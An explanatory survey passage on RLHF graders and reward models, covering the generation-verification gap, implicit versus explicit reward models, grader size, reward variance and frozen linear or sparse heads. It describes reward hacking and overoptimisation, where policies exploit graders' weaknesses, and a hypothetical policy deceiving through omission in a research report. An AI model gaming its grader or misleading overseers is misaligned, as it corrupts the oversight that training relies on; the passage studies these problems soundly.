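Q(s, a) = log of the sum of exp(r(answer)) over every complete answer that begins with s and a

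Suppose a summary of the beach post earns a point for mentioning the first date. Applying this rule to a finished summary takes a single check, but applying it to the next word depends on whether the summary has mentioned the date yet, how much room is left, and how likely each continuation is to mention it. Computing Q from r requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, whereas computing the policy's probabilities from Q takes only an exponential and a rescaling. DPO learns something equivalent to Q, so it faces the harder learning problem from the start. Swamy and colleagues know of no way to impose the restriction except to learn a simple grader first and then optimise against it.

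### Two tasks where the advantage vanished

If this explanation is right, a grader shouldn't help on tasks where the grading rule is as complicated as the policy. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks.

One experiment simplified the policy's job by asking for summaries of at most two words, which reduced the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5. With so few tokens to generate, there is little to plan, and a good policy is almost the same as a list of scores for short phrases. GPT-4o wrote the candidate summaries, labelled the pairs and judged the results, this time on 6,000 posts. A round of online training raised the offline policy's win rate by about one point at most.

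In the other, they made the grader's task more complex by labelling pairs with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the answer in the same order. A grader that followed this rule exactly would need the reference for every post, and a policy that had the references could copy them out. Online training gave no improvement. A second pass of offline training raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

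Both results match the prediction, which is better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards, but each has another possible cause. Two-word summaries leave little room for one method to beat another. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model had to rank summaries of posts without seeing the references, so its rankings may have been too poor to help. A direct test would vary the difficulty of writing while keeping the reward model's accuracy fixed.

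The ROUGE-L task also exposes a weakness in the second step of the argument. A rule can be quick to apply but take many labels to learn. Anyone who has the reference summary can compute the score instantly, so recognising a good answer is easy. But the rule for scoring answers to all posts contains the text of every reference, and a learner can't infer one post's reference from labels on another. People also recognise a good joke at once, but the rule for good jokes may still be long.

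### Savings with and without a gap

The argument's conclusion can also hold for other reasons. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to solve problems within H tokens. One imitates n correct solutions from an expert, and the other uses right-or-wrong labels on n of the model's own attempts. In the worst case, imitation falls short of the best achievable performance by order H/√n, while a simple method that uses the labels, or a verifier trained on them, falls short by at most order H/n. At these rates, cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes 100 times as many expert solutions but only ten times as many labels.

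Setlur and colleagues' result depends on the starting model, which must already produce correct solutions in varied ways and have a reasonable chance of doing better than its own average. They don't assume that checking is easier to learn than solving. An imitator has to reproduce the full variety of the expert's solutions, including slow ones, while a learner with labels can concentrate on solutions that work. The two methods receive different kinds of data, so the comparison isn't directly about preference labels.

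*Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao et al., 2025) found the same pattern in robotics. A closed door may look the same whether it needs a push or a pull, so a robot has to try one and learn from the result. In a simulation with doors, drawers and similar objects, a policy that saw the history of earlier attempts failed to open 20% of them. Another policy proposed actions without seeing the history, and a verifier that did see it scored those actions. Together they failed on only 2%. The verifier learned from scores computed by the simulator, which are much less noisy than human labels.

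*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact version of the claim about simplicity, for a reward model and DPO trained on the same comparisons. It proves that in a constructed case where the true reward is *sparse*, roughly meaning that only a few of many possible features matter, a separate reward model needs far fewer samples than DPO to learn that reward. It also shows that if the networks can't represent the true reward or can't represent the best policy, either method can do better, depending on which one they can't represent. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, object that the sparse case uses unusual reward models and an estimation method designed for that particular reward. The proof shows that learning the reward with fewer samples is possible, but not that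 ordinary training achieves this.

### The policy as its own reward model

A policy trained by DPO contains an *implicit reward model*, which scores an answer y to a prompt x by how much more likely training has made it:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

An ordinary, or *explicit*, reward model can start from the same network as an implicit one and train on the same pairs with the same loss, but it computes the score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Explicit models usually rank new answers more accurately. Swamy and colleagues found this on held-out summaries. They also found that models with higher held-out accuracy picked better summaries in best-of-n selection, and that this advantage grew with n. They attribute the difference in accuracy to the generation–verification gap, because the implicit model has to learn a policy while the explicit one only has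 to learn a rule for judging.

Razin and colleagues dispute this. They prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the policy becomes at most exp(δ/β) times as likely to write a correct answer. With β = 1 and a margin of 2, or 88% confidence in each comparison, that factor is 7.4. A policy that initially wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts would still almost never write one. The implicit score measures the relative change in an answer's probability, so it can rank answers correctly while the probability of a correct one remains tiny.

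They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known. A 1-billion-parameter model trained as an implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. The implicit model generated no correct routes when asked to find them.

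Razin and colleagues offer an alternative explanation based on how training affects individual words. Training an explicit model on one answer mainly raises the scores of answers with similar internal representations, and these tend to have similar meanings. Training an implicit model raises the probability of that answer's particular tokens. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, the others must fall, including synonyms that would also fit. For example, making "agree" more likely after "Yes, I" makes "concur" less likely.

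In a small experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with four agreeing answers always preferred to four disagreeing ones. Both types ranked those answers perfectly on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement when the wording was unfamiliar.

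The results on ordinary data are less one-sided. The table gives average accuracy for six starting models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
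| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models are much better when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. But after training on chat, implicit models did ten points better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't establish why. A developer who expects a policy to move into new subjects therefore can't assume the explicit model is safer.

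The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Razin and colleagues show that a policy can learn to judge without learning to write, and that training achieves this on one artificial task. They don't show that learning to judge summaries through a policy's probabilities takes as few labels as learning to judge them directly. They accept that a generation–verification gap may explain why policies trained through a reward model write better than policies trained by DPO, but reject it as an explanation for differences in accuracy between graders. LLM graders that use the probability of the word "yes" as a score behave like explicit reward models, and the conclusions hold for them too.

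### Answers that are hard to judge

The argument is strongest where someone can check an answer completely and with little work. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good verifier: its verdicts match the truth, using it takes far less work than producing an answer, and a policy trained against it can't systematically get false claims accepted. According to the paper, only formal domains such as proof checking, running programs and the rules of games have verifiers that meet all three, and every substitute fails the third under enough optimisation. As evidence for that failure, it cites work by Gao and colleagues, which covers reward models but not every kind of substitute.

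Summarizing Reddit posts is not a formal domain, but a labeller can check a summary against the post in a minute. A long research report is harder to check. Suppose a policy writes a report on a drug's side effects that cites 40 studies accurately but omits the one large trial that found serious harm. A reader can check all 40 citations without finding a fault. To notice the omission, she has to search the literature herself, which is a large part of the work of writing the report. The first step of the argument fails for that part of the task, but it still holds for other parts, such as checking the arithmetic or whether a quotation appears in its source.

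Subtle deception can make an answer harder to check than to write, because a plausible false claim may take a minute to invent and a week to refute. It can also be impossible to detect from the answer alone. If one policy omits the trial because it never found it, and another omits it to mislead, their reports may be identical, and then no scoring rule, however complex, can separate them. The grader would need other evidence, such as a record of the pages each policy opened.

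The gap therefore depends on what the grader can access as well as on the task. *RLSR* (2025), which studies models trained on their own judgements, proposes widening the gap by giving the judge tools that the policy lacks. For example, if the policy has to solve a competition problem by reasoning, a judge that can run code can check the answer by brute force.

Swamy and colleagues expect a grader to help more on longer tasks that require more planning. That is plausible for a program graded by whether it passes its tests, because the check doesn't grow as the program gets harder to write. It is much less plausible for a research report, where each added page gives the reader more to check.

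Hard-to-judge tasks also undermine the third step, which assumes that the labels record the rule the developer wants the grader to learn. If annotators can't detect omissions, the number of citations may predict their labels well. The preference for simple rules then helps the grader learn this shortcut, as with length in summaries.

### A simple rule in a large network

Swamy and colleagues' explanation doesn't require a small grader. In their main experiments, the reward model was the same size as the policy, and they attribute the advantage to the rule the reward model learned.

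They did vary the reward model's size in best-of-n selection. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. They take this as evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them, but the results could also be similar because the same labels limited all the reward models. The Pythia models differed in size by a factor of about five, and they didn't train any policies against reward models of different sizes.

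Reducing the network can leave it unable to express the simple rule. For example, a network that can only count words and match phrases can't express "the summary adds nothing that isn't in the post", which is a short rule for a network that already represents what both texts mean. Razin and colleagues' theoretical analysis of explicit reward models assumes a frozen language model with a trained linear layer, much like Yue and Vance's probe. Such a grader can handle new wording only because the frozen network gives sentences with similar meanings similar representations.

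## What happens when the grader is smaller or larger than the policy

Early on, developers sometimes paired a large policy with a much smaller grader. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT to save compute and because training a larger grader could be unstable, so the pairing isn't evidence that a smaller grader gives better results.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their current models, so the pairings from 2025 and 2026 that outsiders can examine come mostly from research papers. In some of these the grader is far larger than the policy. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters against LLM graders with up to 120 billion. A developer who prompts an existing model as a grader doesn't have to train it, so the training instability that OpenAI encountered no longer limits the grader's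 size. Size is also harder to define than it was, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The 120-billion-parameter grader, GPT-OSS-120B, uses about 5 billion.

### The case for a grader that knows what the policy knows

The argument for a simple grader is that it needs fewer labels to learn a scoring rule, but oversight favours a grader with more knowledge. Suppose a policy has learned that two common drugs are dangerous together, and a patient asks whether she can take both. A grader that hasn't learned about the interaction has no basis for scoring the true answer higher, so its score depends on tone, length and detail. Training then doesn't reward the policy for using what it has learned, and if the false answer sounds more helpful, training favours it. To prevent this for every question, the grader would need at least the policy's knowledge.

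A grading rule that is short to state can still take a lot of knowledge to apply, which weakens the claim that grading rules are simple. For example, applying the rule "Penalise false medical claims" requires roughly as many medical facts as answering the questions does.

The argument doesn't imply that the grader must be larger than the policy, because the grader could get facts it lacks from a reference answer or a search tool, or work them out by reasoning for longer than the policy did. It also doesn't need facts that never affect an answer.

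Aggarwal and colleagues report a case in which training against a less capable grader made the policy worse. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects. The grader saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer was equivalent, which can take considerable mathematics. Before training, the policy averaged 13.3% on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks. Training against GPT-OSS-120B raised this to 31.8%, while training against a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier lowered it to 9.5%. A rule-based checker, which often fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, raised it to 16.3%.

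On problems with mostly short numerical answers, training with the same two LLM graders produced almost equally good policies (30.5% and 29.9%). The small verifier was therefore harmful only where checking was hard. Its size may not be the main cause of that harm, though. On 168 difficult cases with human labels, it agreed with the labels 82.7% of the time, while an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model with no special training for checking agreed 92.3% of the time.

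### Graders of five sizes in creative writing

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) varied the sizes of both the grader and the policy. The task was writing short stories, which no program can check. They took pairs of stories from Reddit and treated the one with more votes in each pair as better. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 of these pairs served as the gold model and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

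The gold model then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers used these labels to train two types of LLM grader, each at 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Direct* graders write only their choice, A or B, and were trained to imitate the gold model's choices. *Reasoning* graders write out their reasoning before choosing, and were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct choice.

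The policies had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the grader compared them in both orders, and online DPO trained the policy to prefer the winner. If the two verdicts cancelled out, training skipped the pair.

Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories, which the gold model compared with stories from other runs. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. A lead of d points means an expected win rate of

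1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% and a lead of 400 to 91%.

Larger graders generally trained better policies, even when the grader was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and direct graders, the average of each run's five best ratings was 1467 for the 4-billion-parameter grader, 1513 for 8 billion and 1630 for 14 billion. At those ratings, the policy trained with the largest grader would beat the one trained with the smallest about 72% of the time. Reasoning graders also improved with size, but less consistently, and the 8-billion-parameter grader did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1488 against 1437).

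Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 runs in which doubling the size of a direct grader adds 136 points and doubling the size of the policy adds 176. They warn against using the formula to predict other runs. They also point out that a benefit from a larger grader doesn't show that judging stories is harder than writing them.

The direction of this result agrees with Gao and colleagues' size sweep. However, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much larger than the policy picked summaries no better. Stories may need a more capable grader than summaries do, or training against the grader may expose weaknesses that don't show when it only picks from a few candidates.

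Two features of the experiment favour large graders. All the training labels came from one model applying one set of preferences, so a large grader had few random errors to memorise. The gold model was also large and, like the graders, came from the Qwen3 family. A 14-billion-parameter grader might reproduce its preferences more closely than a small one simply because the two models are more alike.

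### Higher accuracy, worse policies

At each of the five sizes, reasoning graders matched the gold model's labels on held-out pairs more often than direct graders did, but the policies trained with them usually reached lower ratings. The table gives the best rating reached by the policy trained with a direct grader minus the best rating reached by the one trained with a reasoning grader.

| Policy | Grader | Lead of the direct grader's policy (Elo) | 95% interval |
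|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct grader won in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. Five of the intervals exclude zero. But each result comes from a single training run, and the intervals reflect only the limited number of story comparisons, not variation between runs.

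A more accurate version of the same grader could also produce a worse policy. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, saved every 50 steps during training, rose in accuracy from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 steps. The version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, produced a better policy than the final one. Accuracy on held-out pairs was still rising, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. But people wrote all the held-out stories, and the grader may have become better at judging those while becoming worse at judging the policy's.

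One run shows overoptimisation clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, a reasoning grader's rating of the policy it was training rose from 1808 to 1972, while the gold model's rating of that policy fell from 803 to 501. By the end, the policy was slightly behind the 542 reached by a policy whose grader was the same model without any grader training. On average, policies trained by reasoning graders lost 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for those trained by direct graders.

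Raychev and colleagues suggest two possible causes but test neither. First, the reinforcement learning rewarded only the final choice, so a grader could learn reasoning that leads to the right choice on human stories but is unreliable on other stories. Second, the effect of a wrong verdict depends on the pair of stories being compared, so two graders with equal error rates can push a policy in different directions.

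The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a grader worse, because the reasoning and direct graders also learned in different ways. The gold model, like the direct graders, wrote no reasoning and learned by imitation, so its ratings may favour policies trained with those graders.

The researchers checked this by having another model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the two settings where a 4-billion-parameter policy learned from a 4- or 14-billion-parameter grader. It preferred the direct grader's policy in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42–63%. They call this result inconclusive. But leads of 135 and 269 points should have produced about 60 wins, so much of the measured advantage seems specific to the gold model.

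Another reason for doubt is that 94% of the stories from the policy's best point began with the same line when the policy and the direct grader both had 4 billion parameters. The gold model compares two stories at a time, so its scores can't reflect repetition across prompts.

### A small policy and much larger graders

Aggarwal and colleagues held the policy fixed at 1.7 billion parameters and varied the grader. They trained the policy on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check, and did not give the graders the correct answers. To train some of the graders further, they collected 18,774 answers and used GPT-OSS-120B to mark each as right or wrong. The table shows the trained policy's average score on five mathematics competitions.

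| Grader | Extra training for the grader | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | – | 35.2% |
| Athene reward model, 8B | Existing reward model | 29.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model, 8B | Existing reward model | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | None | 35.7% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | None | 38.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Answers by the policy | 37.8% |
| Qwen3, 32B | None | 41.9% |
| Qwen3, 32B | Answers by Llama-3.1, 8B | 41.1% |
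| Qwen3, 32B | Answers by Qwen3, 8B | 40.4% |
| Qwen3, 32B | Answers by the policy | 43.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None | 41.3% |

The policy improved even when its grader was a copy of its own starting model. The grader reasoned before giving a score, which let it catch errors the policy made because it had to answer during training without a long chain of reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter grader was better still, but a 120-billion-parameter grader brought no further gain.

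The large grader benefited from extra training only when it was trained on the policy's own answers. Graders trained on other models' answers became more accurate at judging such answers, but produced slightly worse policies than the same model without extra training. The small grader's accuracy barely improved when it was trained on the policy's answers. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a grader needs to be clearly more capable than the policy and to learn from that policy's answers.

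The evidence that a larger grader helps is stronger than the evidence that extra training does. Most of the best grader's lead comes from one competition, HMMT24. On the other four, it averages 45.9%, compared with 45.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter grader. The untrained 32-billion-parameter grader still leads the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter one by almost four points on those four, so the advantage of size doesn't depend on HMMT24.

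Giving the large grader the correct answers made its judgements about ten percentage points more accurate, but the resulting policy scored 43.2%, no better than the policy trained without them. So on these problems, the extra knowledge had little effect on training once the grader was already good at judging.

Even the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 grader, which reasoned before scoring, trained a better policy than the 8-billion-parameter reward models did. In creative writing, though, reasoning seemed to hurt. A grader has something to work out in mathematics, so longer reasoning can expose a real error, but when the grader compares two stories, it may only produce a more elaborate justification. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

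### Results that seem to favour smaller graders

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, December 2024) reports the result that best fits the worry about noisy labels. Hou, Du and colleagues trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, about 40% of it general chat and the rest mathematics and code, and then trained a 9-billion-parameter policy against each. The policy trained against the larger reward model did better on mathematics, science questions and code, but the one trained against the smaller model did clearly better on AlignBench, a test of general preferences.

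Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have overfitted the noise in the human preferences. The results fit this explanation, because the labels for mathematics and code recorded whether an answer was correct and should have contained much less noise than the preference labels. But the researchers didn't measure the noise, test a cleaned dataset or compare more than two sizes, so the explanation remains a guess. The AlignBench result became much worse when the policy trained on 16 answers per prompt, which suggests that the amount of optimisation mattered too.

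A comparison of *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution, suggests that larger graders work better. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 64 solutions to each problem, and the grader picked one. Without a grader, the policy solved 29.4% of the problems in MATH500, a difficult test set.

| Solutions to choose from | 1B grader | 3B grader |
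|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 16 | 37.0% | 38.9% |
| 32 | 36.4% | 40.8% |
| 64 | 36.3% | 41.9% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the smaller grader's result as severe reward hacking and cite a drop of about two points between 16 and 64 solutions, but their figures show a drop of only 0.7 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Adding more solutions clearly stopped improving the small grader's selections, while the larger grader's kept improving, but it isn't clear that the small grader's selections got worse. The experiment also used the graders only to select solutions, and a policy trained against the small grader could have found more of its errors.

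### Accurate graders that teach slowly

A grader can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be a poor teacher if its scores are too close together. Suppose a policy writes only two answers, the better one with probability p, and the grader scores the better one higher by a gap g. Gradient ascent on the average score changes p at the rate

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²g

A gap of 0.05 therefore takes 20 times as long as a gap of 1 to produce the same improvement, even though accuracy is 100% in both cases.

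For many answers, the relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a grader gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. In the two-answer example, it is p(1 − p)g². Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the policy's average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

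Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum by a factor of 10. The result holds for any accuracy. The proof assumes exact gradients and tiny training steps, neither of which is realistic.

One experiment tested this idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and an existing reward model as the gold standard. One grader ranked all answers exactly as the gold model did but gave them scores that were closer together, with a reward variance of 0.11. The policy improved much more slowly with this grader than with ordinary reward models, which had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. For the first couple of epochs, training on an ordinary reward model even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself.

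The advantage of high variance was temporary. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the ordinary reward models and could fall. Variance affects how fast a policy moves, but whether it moves in the right direction depends on accuracy. After one epoch, the average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement in gold score better than either alone (correlation 0.94, against 0.83 for variance), but this result comes from only six graders.

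Close scores don't hurt best-of-n selection, because only the ranking matters. A grader that selects well may therefore still train the policy slowly. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise their variance, but it would enlarge the grader's errors by the same factor. Some training algorithms, including GRPO, divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. If a grader can barely distinguish the answers, this division makes tiny, perhaps meaningless differences count as much as large ones.

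Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the grader. Suppose a grader gives one proof a high score and everything else the same low score. If a policy sometimes writes that proof, its scores vary enough to provide a useful signal, but if it almost never does, its scores are nearly identical. Razin and colleagues prove that the better of two graders can therefore depend on the starting policy, and they observed this with four public reward models. A ranking of graders on a fixed benchmark can't capture this dependence.

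Low variance doesn't explain the reasoning graders' poor results in creative writing. Those graders only chose between two stories, so a narrow preference counted as much as a strong one. The closest equivalent to low variance would be a grader choosing a different story when their order changed, and those pairs were removed from training.

### Whether stronger policies exploit a grader sooner

A more capable policy might find a fixed grader's weaknesses faster. In Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes, it didn't.

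In the creative-writing runs, the effect of policy size on when the gold rating peaked depended on the type of grader. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end, at about step 460. With a direct grader of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until step 450, so a larger policy doesn't always stop benefiting from its grader sooner. Even with the reasoning grader, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached a higher peak than the smaller policies before it declined.

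These findings don't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared results by KL. The story-writing results are by training step, and a larger policy may move further in each step. Raychev and colleagues kept only processed KL figures and advise against drawing precise conclusions from them.

Hou and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from a fixed grader. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. The grader may have missed the stronger policy's errors, but a stronger policy also makes fewer errors and so has less to gain. The improvement also shrank with policy size under a 200-billion-parameter reward model, which suggests that the smaller grader's size wasn't the only reason. A smaller gain also isn't evidence that the policy overoptimised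 the reward.

The labels can also limit how well a grader works. Zhang and colleagues labelled each step of a solution automatically by having a model complete the solution 16 times from that point and checking how often it reached the right answer. A weak model may fail to finish a correct but difficult approach, so the step gets a low score. A grader trained on these labels may then penalise a stronger policy for steps from which that policy could have reached the right answer. This is an example of the oversight problem, and a larger grader trained on the same labels could learn the same mistake.

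Zhang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter grader to select answers from a policy stronger than the model behind the grader's labels. The weaker grader raised accuracy from 66.2% to 70.4% when it chose among eight candidates, but accuracy was no higher when it chose among 64.

### Size, prior knowledge and labels

Larger models in the same family usually know more before they are used as graders, so an experiment that changes a grader's size also changes its knowledge. Aggarwal and colleagues' study included graders that had not been fitted to labels for the task, so the advantage of 32 billion parameters over 1.7 billion must come from what the models already knew and how well they could reason. Size alone doesn't make a better grader, since the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model graded mathematics better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which barely improved the policy.

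In creative writing, fitting the labels mattered much more. The 4-billion-parameter model agreed with the gold model on 60% of pairs before training as a reasoning grader and on about 83% afterwards. As a direct grader, it produced a policy with a peak rating of 476 before the grader was trained and 961 afterwards. A general model may contain plenty of information about fiction but still be unable to predict which stories a particular group of readers will vote for. It has to learn those preferences from the labels, and overfitting to them could cancel the benefit of a larger network.

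These experiments provide little evidence about this risk. Raychev and colleagues and Razin and colleagues both used labels from a gold model, which lacked the random errors human annotators make. Hou and colleagues used preference data that probably contained such errors, and only in their comparison, of those covered here, did a larger reward model do clearly worse. None of the three varied grader size and label noise together. Even an experiment that did would not isolate the effect of capacity if the larger graders had also learned more in pretraining. To isolate it, researchers would have to start every grader from the same pretrained network, train them all on the same noisy labels, and vary only how much of the network that training can change.

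## Ways to restrict what a reward model can learn

A developer can limit a reward model's capacity while keeping a large pretrained network's knowledge by restricting how much of the network can change during training. The strictest version freezes the whole network and trains only a final layer that turns its internal state into a score.

### A linear head on a frozen network

With everything else frozen, the score is

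r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

where h is the list of numbers in the network's internal state after it has processed prompt x and answer y, and w is a list of trained weights, one for each number. In a 1-billion-parameter model, h typically has about 2,000 entries, so training sets about 2,000 weights and leaves a billion alone. This *linear head*, the same design as Yue and Vance's probe, can't learn any new feature of a text. It can only learn how much each existing feature should count.

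The grader can still judge complex qualities of a reply, because the network computes the features in h using what it learned in pretraining. If part of h reflects whether a reply is rude, a few labels are enough to give rudeness a negative weight, and the head doesn't have to learn from them which words are rude.

With 65,000 comparisons, the last term of the classical capacity bound is about 773 for 7 billion trained weights and 0.42 for 2,048. The smaller value is below 1, the highest possible error rate, but still too large to guarantee good accuracy.

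When there are fewer labels than weights, a penalty on the size of the weights helps. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, show that with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² exactly one set of weights minimises the loss. In its simplest form, their result is

w = (1/λ) × average of [p × (h(chosen) − h(rejected))]

where p is the probability that the head still gives to the rejected answer. Mislabelled pairs still pull hardest, but p can't exceed one, so the weights and the margins stay finite.

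#### How accurate linear heads are

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) froze a model with 2.6 billion parameters and fitted a head with 2,048 weights to its internal states, using 32,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. On 8,000 new pairs, the head picked the human-preferred reply 61.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for always picking the longer reply. With a compressed version of the same internal states, a small nonlinear network reached 64.9% and a linear head reached 62.5%.

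These figures look poor partly because the test labels are noisy. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a measured accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 73%. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, suggest that a head with about 60% accuracy is close to the human ceiling, because annotators of this dataset agree only 63% of the time. But a good grader can agree with one noisy labeller more often than two noisy labellers agree with each other, so its measured accuracy can exceed 63%.

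Less restricted reward models score higher. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 58,000 labels from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, and it matched 69.5% of the held-out labels. The eight-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much freezing reduces agreement with the labels, because the test pairs and the training differed.

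Training few parameters does not prevent a flawed evaluation. Kirin earlier reported scores of 84.5% for a linear head and 95.2% for a nonlinear grader with 4.7 million parameters, but has withdrawn both. The test of the linear head included pairs from its training data. The test of the nonlinear grader always put the preferred reply first, and the grader had learned to favour whichever reply came first. In a repeat of that test, it scored 94.9% with the original order and 19.2% with the order reversed.

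#### Shortcuts in a small head

Li and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen vision-language models to judge image captions. Each training pair contained a caption from the web and a copy with an added error, such as a red fence changed to blue, so the training used no human preference labels. On one benchmark, a head on a 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points. Training the head took about a thousandth of the compute needed to train the full network.

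The result depended heavily on the training pairs. When Li and colleagues paired human captions with the policy's own captions for the same images, the head scored below chance on a benchmark. In best-of-n selection, it picked the captions with more invented content in every setting. Human and machine captions also differ in length and style, and a couple of thousand weights are more than enough to learn those differences.

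Benchmark accuracy was also a poor guide to a head's usefulness. Two heads trained on different halves of the edited captions had about the same benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in recognising invented content. The researchers then retrained the head on the policy's own captions, which automatic checks had labelled. Using this head to select captions cut the share that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 points, although the head's benchmark scores fell.

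Freezing the network can also keep the reward model from learning real preferences, if they depend on something the network doesn't represent in a form the head can use. With 15,000 pairs from an existing preference dataset, Li and colleagues gained 11 points of accuracy by training the whole network instead of only the head.

### Sparse heads

A stricter version assumes that only a few features matter. It adds an *L1 penalty*, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, to the log loss. This penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so a feature that barely helps ends up with a weight of exactly zero.

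Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, work out how many labels this can save. Suppose the true reward is linear in d known features, and only k of them have non-zero weights. With n comparisons, the best achievable squared error in the score differences is of order

- d/n without using sparsity
- k log(d/k)/n when the learner exploits it

For d = 2,048 and k = 20, the second rate requires about 22 times fewer labels, ignoring constants. But reaching it can mean trying every possible set of 20 features, which isn't feasible.

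The L1 penalty is feasible but has weaker guarantees. If the features aren't too strongly correlated in the compared pairs, the error is of order k log(d)/n, about 13 times smaller than without sparsity. Otherwise, the guarantee is only of order √(k log(d)/n). In this example, that is better than the d/n error without sparsity only below about 27,000 labels, so sparsity helps most when labels are scarce.

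Yao and colleagues report that sparse methods also improved prediction on language-model preference data, but they didn't train a policy. Their error measure covers only the pairs that labellers compared, so a head with low error could still score the unusual answers that a policy finds very badly.

The assumption behind sparsity is also doubtful for a neural network. People may care about only a few things, but the network can spread each of them over hundreds of the numbers in h, and then the right weights aren't sparse. An L1 penalty removes preferences that depend on many weak signals, such as tone, before those that depend on a single strong signal, such as length.

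### Low-rank adapters

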